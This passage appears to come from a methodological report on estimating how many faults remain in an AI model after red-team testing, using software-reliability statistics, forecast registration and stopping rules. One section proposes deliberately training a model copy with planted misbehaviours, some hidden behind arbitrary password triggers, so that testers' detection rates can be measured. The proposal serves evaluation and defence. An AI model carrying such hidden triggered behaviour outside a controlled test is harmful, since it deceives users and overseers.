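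Suppose eight forecasts give values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.80. Seven are below 0.5, so most failures arrived sooner than the model predicted. If the forecasts were right, the chance of seven or more values below 0.5 would be only 3.5%, so the model is probably too optimistic.

Abdel-Ghaly applied the method to 136 failures from one of Musa's data sets. Jelinski and Moranda's model was too optimistic, and Littlewood and Verrall's was too pessimistic. The order of the values also mattered, because for Jelinski and Moranda's model 24 of 55 were above 0.5 up to about the 90th failure, but only 10 of 46 after that. Littlewood and Sofer noticed the same change. Musa, who had collected the data, knew of nothing in the testing that would explain it, so a model that has worked for 90 failures can stop working without warning.

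Useless forecasts can also pass a u-plot. The thesis describes a method that predicts each wait from only the previous two. Its errors balance out, so its u-plot looks better than either model's, but its forecasts fluctuate widely with each new failure.

The prequential likelihood exposes this weakness. It is the product of the probabilities that a model gave, in advance, to each result that then occurred. Suppose model A forecasts an average of three new faults in the first week, two in the second and one in the third, while model B forecasts three every week. Testers find two, three and three. With Poisson forecasts, the products are

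A: 0.224 × 0.180 × 0.061 = 0.0025

B: 0.224 × 0.224 × 0.224 = 0.0112.

The results therefore favour B by 4.5 to 1. On Musa's data, the same calculation favoured Littlewood and Verrall's model by about 390 billion to 1 over the two-wait method and by about 840 to 1 over Jelinski and Moranda's model. After 95 failures, however, it had favoured Jelinski and Moranda's model over Littlewood and Verrall's by 6.5 to 1. A red team that has found four faults has far too little data to rank models this way, and even the best model may be poor.

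### Planting known faults

Developers can also check the detected fraction, F, directly by planting faults and counting how many the testers find. The calculation is like capture–recapture, with the planted faults as the first list. For an AI model, a developer could train a copy to misbehave in ten ways and give it to testers who do not know what those ways are.

Suppose the testers find seven of the ten planted faults, along with four natural faults. F is then about 0.7, and the gamma prior from the running example gives 2.5 natural faults remaining. But seven out of ten is compatible with a true fraction from 35% to 93%, which would put the number remaining anywhere from 7.6 down to 0.5. Estimating F to within ten percentage points would take about 80 planted faults.

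Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Someone has to design the examples that teach the behaviour, so it is likely to have a clear trigger and an obvious result. A natural fault may appear only after an attack that nobody at the company has thought of. If testers find 70% of planted faults but only 40% of natural ones, 6.7 natural faults remain instead of 2.5. Planted behaviours can also be harder to find, for example if the trigger is an arbitrary password that no tester would guess.

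Faults already found in an earlier version of the model make more realistic test cases. A developer could give that version to new testers who have not read about its weaknesses. This avoids artificial triggers, but the known faults are probably easier to find than average too, because somebody has already found them.

### Registering forecasts before release

A developer that registers its forecast before release cannot later adjust the method to fit the outcome. OpenAI has begun to register forecasts of misbehaviour rates in this way. For the chat model, the forecast could give an 80% range for the number of new faults reported in the first 90 days. It should also state the counting rules and the expected amount of use, because people will report fewer faults if they use the model less.

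If the ranges are well calibrated, about four in five will contain the result. If only two of the first five do, that is a warning but not proof of poor calibration, because well-calibrated ranges would do that badly 6% of the time. Four or fewer out of ten would be much stronger evidence, because well-calibrated ranges would do that badly only 0.6% of the time. But the testers, the attackers and the type of model may all have changed by the tenth release. A developer can get more results from each release by forecasting ten kinds of failure separately, although a single wrong assumption could spoil all ten forecasts.

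There may never be enough outcomes to check a forecast of severe harm. Suppose a developer forecasts a 1% chance per year that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, and the true chance is 5%. Ten years without a catastrophe would still favour 1% over 5%, though only by 1.5 to 1. If the true chance were 1%, it would take about 73 years without a catastrophe to favour that figure over 5% by 20 to 1.

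Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model, because waiting for the outcomes would defeat the purpose of the forecast. For example, an experiment can measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers, and the analyst can compare the result with the figure in the risk model. The analyst can also vary each input to see which ones affect the estimate most. These checks can reveal where the final estimate is weakest but can't confirm that it is right.

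### What to report

Readers cannot judge an estimate of remaining faults unless they know how the analyst reached it. A report on the chat model could include the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | Any usable step towards a harmful goal, at the stated severity or above |
| Fault | A group of failures that one planned fix should stop |
| Exposure | 100 hours of expert testing on a named version, with four faults found |
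| Prior | Mean of 12 faults, including five that no expert named; gamma distribution with shape 6 and rate 0.5 |
| Detected fraction | 0.5, from the testers' record on earlier models |
| Result | Five undiscovered faults expected, with a 95% interval of one to ten |
| Known breaches of the assumptions | Testers shared findings; some faults are probably harder to find; developers retrained the model after testing |

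For each model assumption that doesn't hold, the report should give the direction in which this probably shifts the estimate. For example, if some faults are harder to find than others, the forecast for further testing will be too optimistic. The report should also list what the count leaves out. Wood, for example, used only faults from the two most serious of Tandem's four severity levels because testers seldom reported the others.

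The interval of one to ten faults assumes that both the prior and the value of F are right, so the report also needs a table showing the expected number of faults under other reasonable assumptions.

| Prior mean | F = 0.2 | F = 0.5 | F = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 faults | 8.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 faults | 11.4 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| 18 faults | 14.9 | 6.5 | 0.9 |

The estimate less than doubles when the prior mean triples, but it increases 16-fold from the strongest test to the weakest. The developer would therefore learn more from a better estimate of F than from interviewing experts again.

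Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for each assumption and the analyst's confidence in it. The analyst can then revise the estimate when something, such as a new kind of attack, undermines an assumption, instead of waiting for a scheduled review.

### How accurate the estimate has to be

How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues note that rough or directional estimates may be enough for setting priorities, while enforcing a risk threshold may require cautious assumptions and upper limits.

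One common use of the estimate is to decide when to stop testing. Wiper and Wilson choose the length of a further test by minimising the expected total cost of testers, repairs, delay and failures after release. A simpler rule is to keep testing as long as the next hour is worth more than it costs. Suppose an hour costs $2,000, including delay, and finding a fault before release saves $200,000 after paying for the repair. The table applies this rule to the chat model after four discoveries in 100 hours, with the gamma prior.

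| Detected fraction | Faults remaining | Value of the next hour of testing | Chance that at most two faults remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.4 | $5,100 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | $6,900 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | $3,300 | 96% |

The number of remaining faults varies by a factor of 16, but the value of the next hour of testing varies only by a factor of two, because a weaker test leaves more faults but each is harder to find. Testing should continue in all three cases, so estimating the discovery rate to within a factor of about 1.6 is enough for this decision.

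How much longer to test is less certain. If the detection rate stays constant, the best time to stop is after another 420 hours in the first row but only 22 in the last, so it makes sense to add testing in short blocks and recalculate after each one.

The rule shows when this kind of testing stops being worthwhile, which may be long before the model is safe. In the earlier example of six easy and six hard faults, it would end testing after about 50 more hours, with about five faults left, nearly all of them hard. Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, combined stopping rules for the Space Shuttle's flight software with safety criteria and a risk analysis. An AI developer would likewise need a separate safety limit.

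Choosing between two test plans requires a less accurate estimate, because only their ranking matters. In the same example, 0.6 easy and 5.4 hard faults remain after 100 hours. Another 100 hours with the same team would find 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 1.1 faults on average. A fresh team with different methods that found half of each kind would find 3.0. Doubling the number of faults would double both figures and leave the fresh team ahead. With these detection rates, the fresh team is the better choice whenever more hard faults than easy ones remain, which is far easier to judge than the total number of faults.

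Certifying that a model is safe enough is the most demanding use of the estimate. Suppose a regulator requires 95% confidence that at most two faults remain. The chat model passes if F is 0.9, because the probability that at most two faults remain is then 96%, but it fails badly if F is 0.5. To show with 95% confidence that F is at least 0.9, testers would have to find all of 29 planted faults that were as hard to find as natural ones. The regulator would also need to know how often people would trigger the remaining faults and how much harm each could do, because even one severe fault might be unacceptable.
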